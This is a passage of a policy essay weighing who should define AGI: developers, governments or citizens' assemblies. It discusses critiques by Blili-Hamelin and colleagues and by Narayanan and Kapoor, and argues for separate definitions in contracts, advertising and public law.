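The argument for a shared definition is sound, but companies could still keep their own. Under American securities rules, a listed company may publish its own profit figure, but it must also show how that figure differs from the one under standard accounting rules. A developer could likewise announce AGI by its own definition if it also published its system's results under the shared one.

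### Expertise, bad ideas and public interests

Developers know their systems better than anyone else. They have the training data, the unreleased versions and the results of failed tests, so an outside panel may overlook something the company's engineers could have pointed out. That is a good reason to hear from the engineers, but it doesn't mean they should decide. In court, expert witnesses often know more than the judge, but the judge still decides the case. Most definitions of AGI also compare a system with people in other occupations, and an engineer who understands a model well may not know what makes someone good at nursing, for example.

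An official definition could also preserve a mistake. *Unsocial Intelligence* cites sociologists who found that organisations take a common measure, such as grades of grain or university rankings, for granted once they have built their work around it. It also cites critics of the levels of driving automation, who argue that they promote a single vision of transport in which automation is the future. If governments funded research according to an official definition of AGI, laboratories might neglect whatever it left out.

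A field can neglect a promising method even without an official definition. AI researchers neglected deep learning, the method behind today's models, for decades, while the industry invested heavily in expert systems, which follow hand-written rules. Developers' definitions are easier to revise than official ones, but a company can also revise them for its own convenience. Developers can train models to any fixed set of test questions, whoever chose it. Regular reviews would help keep an official definition up to date, and new tasks would reduce training to the test.

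Public bodies also have interests. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, describes the US government under Presidents Biden and Trump as the "chief enabler" of American companies in a race to AGI. It says both administrations used investment, executive power and a lack of regulation to keep those companies ahead. A government with that aim might declare AGI early to claim a lead over its rivals, or late to spare its companies new duties. International bodies can also represent countries unequally. *Unsocial Intelligence* reports that developed countries supplied 89 percent of government reviews of the UN climate science panel's policy summary.

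This is a serious objection to giving one government the decision, but it does little to support leaving it with developers. Officials can lose elections and have their decisions overturned in court, whereas a company's customers have no comparable power over its board. A panel of several governments and other groups also makes it harder for any one interest to prevail.

### Whether a definition can be neutral

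*Unsocial Intelligence*, by Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Leif Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart, questions whether anyone could define AGI neutrally, because calling behaviour intelligent partly means approving of it. Facts about machines cannot settle which abilities are worth having, and existing definitions and theories differ on several such value judgements.

| Choice | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
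| What work counts? | Work that people pay for, as in OpenAI's charter | Other things people value as well, as in DeepMind's 2023 levels |
| Are physical tasks included? | Yes, as in the test of making coffee in a stranger's kitchen | No, as in DeepMind's levels |
| What is the machine compared with? | One person, as in most tests | Groups, up to the whole of humanity, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests |
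| Must it judge its own goals? | No, it only has to achieve the goals it has | Yes, it should be able to question whether a goal is worthwhile |

Even a claim that sounds technical can depend on a choice about which abilities matter most. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that language models already had "the most important parts" of AGI, while acknowledging that the models were poor at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. They were in effect treating those abilities as less important, and people whose work relies on them, such as accountants, might have disagreed.

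The three researchers are right that no definition is free of values, but a definition can still be independent of any one company. A speed limit also depends on values, because it weighs shorter journeys against deaths, yet nobody concludes that drivers should each set their own. If anything, the argument strengthens the case against leaving the definition to a developer, because the developer would be choosing values for other people. It also counts against leaving the choice to a few scientists. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, gave their ten abilities equal weight, though no experiment could show that hearing matters exactly as much as reasoning.

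*Unsocial Intelligence* therefore calls for the people whom AI affects to help define it. The paper argues that it would not be enough for experts to publish their reasoning, because most people lack the training to work out what a different choice would have meant for them. It suggests using elected representatives and citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group of ordinary people studies and debates an issue, rather than holding a referendum on every question. Specialists would stay involved.

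One of their examples comes from community forestry in India and Nepal. Women were the main users of the local forests, but many forestry groups admitted only one person per household, usually a man, and met when women had work at home. As a result, the groups managed the forests less fairly and less efficiently. A test of office work could have the same defect if only engineers design it. The engineers might measure how quickly a system closes a complaint, while people who answer the phones would know that an angry customer often needs to talk first.

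Participation would help most in deciding which work counts and how to weigh a false alarm against a missed warning, and much less in deciding how many tasks make a test reliable. It also takes time, and *Unsocial Intelligence* does not explain who would decide if an assembly and the specialists disagreed.

### AGI as a goal for research

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart went further in a later paper with 13 other researchers. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the field should give up AGI as its main goal and deliberately offer no definition of it. They think AGI makes six existing problems worse:

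- People who use the same word wrongly assume that they agree.
- Vague concepts lead to experiments whose claims nobody can refute.
- Researchers present choices about values as purely technical.
- Money, fashion or luck determines which goals the field adopts.
- Developers rely on a system's generality to put off deciding what it is for.
- The field leaves many communities and disciplines out of its decisions.

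They recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals and include more people in choosing them. They concede that a better definition of AGI might solve these problems, but doubt that it would go far enough. People who want AGI as a goal often want one grand vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals. The term also has such strong associations that even careful researchers may feed the hype. If the field needs a single goal, they think it should be to benefit human beings.

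The paper argues convincingly that these problems exist, but less convincingly that the goal of AGI causes them. Researchers also chase benchmark scores and make vague claims in parts of AI that have nothing to do with AGI. Pursuing AGI has also produced results. OpenAI, which pursues it openly, has built a model that found a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, although this does not prove that several narrower goals would have achieved less.

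Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also leave room for a shared definition. They accept in a footnote that strong consensus may be crucial when people have to act together, as on climate change. A treaty on advanced AI would be another such case. Governments could agree on one threshold for safety tests while researchers pursued many different goals.

### AGI as a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether policy should depend on AGI at all. In a May 2025 essay on their site AI Snake Oil, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb's makers knew they had succeeded because it exploded, and it changed world politics almost at once. They argue that AGI would have no obvious moment of arrival, and that its effects would be slow because businesses take decades to reorganise around a new technology. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth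 averaged less than 3 percent.

They conclude that a company's declaration of AGI is "not an actionable event" for businesses or policymakers, and they find a flaw in each common kind of definition. Whether a system meets a definition based on economic effects depends on society as much as on the system. An AI cannot outperform a medical researcher, for example, if nobody lets it run experiments on patients. Definitions that require a humanlike mind depend on something very hard to observe. Definitions based on benchmarks encourage companies to build systems that beat the benchmarks without being useful.

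That was not true of Microsoft in May 2025, when a declaration of AGI by OpenAI could still have ended its share of OpenAI's revenue. But for governments, events have supported the claim. When Brockman said in September 2026 that AGI was here, no official gained or lost any power. Neither the American framework for reviewing new models nor the European Commission's powers to evaluate them depended on whether Astra was AGI. As Constantin notes, the framework was voluntary, and the Commission's powers begin only once a model is on the market.

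The forecast in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will spread slowly is less certain. The paper observed that nobody had yet released a useful agent for booking travel, but 16 months later Astra was searching for food and booking a tennis court. OpenAI describes two schools of thought, only one of which holds that AI is a "normal technology" to which society will have time to adapt. If AI spreads much faster than electricity did, governments will need earlier warnings.

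Some agreements will also need a trigger. Developers might accept three months of outside safety tests for an exceptionally powerful system but not for every minor update, so they have to agree in advance on what will trigger the tests.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They want early warning of recursive self-improvement, and they point out that such self-improvement could come before AGI or long after it. A warning system also needs a threshold, so they object to using AGI as the trigger rather than to having a trigger at all. Yoshua Bengio has moved in a similar direction, although he co-wrote the 2025 definition. According to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), he thinks AI's abilities are too uneven for AGI to be a useful milestone, and that scientists should test for dangerous abilities, which AI may already have.

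OpenAI compares the standards it would like for AI to building codes and fire standards. This comparison supports using specific triggers, because a fire code sets a separate threshold for each rule. It may require a second exit above a certain number of occupants and sprinklers in buildings above a certain height, without an official first having to declare the building dangerous.

### Different definitions for different uses

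*Unsocial Intelligence* asks whether the best standard for assessing risk would also be the best for measuring progress. There is little reason to expect that it would be. Laws often set several thresholds for one idea, such as being old enough. Many American teenagers can drive at 16 but cannot vote until 18 or buy alcohol until 21. People use "AGI" for at least four purposes that differ as much as these.

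In a private contract, the two companies can choose any wording for the definition and anyone to decide whether it has been met, as long as they don't put others at risk. If large sums depend on the definition, shareholders have a good claim to see it, but Amazon's redacted filing did not show it.

A corporate mission is a promise to people beyond the board, including donors and employees who may rely on it for years. OpenAI's 2018 charter, for example, promised that the company would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and would help it instead. A company must be able to write its own goals, but donors and employees need protection against a board that quietly changes the meaning of AGI when the promise becomes hard to keep.

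In advertising, the customer's understanding matters more than the company's. Ng believes the public takes AGI to mean computers that are as intelligent as people and can do most or all knowledge work. If he is right, a company that sells a weaker system as AGI misleads its customers even if the system meets a definition on the company's website.

The case for a definition independent of developers is strongest in public law, because the law binds people who never agreed to it and may send them to prison. Lawmakers should write the definition, and a public body or court should apply it. Lawmakers may not need the term AGI, since they can name a specific dangerous ability in the law instead.

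If there were several definitions, a company could quote whichever suited it. Suppose two companies, Northlight and Harbour, agree that AGI means a score of 85 percent on a test, and an outside panel confirms that a system has reached it. Northlight could then advertise "independently verified AGI", although the panel had only checked the score against a threshold the companies chose for their own purposes. A rule for advertisements and financial filings could prevent this by requiring anyone who claims to have built AGI to state the definition, the test and who made the decision.
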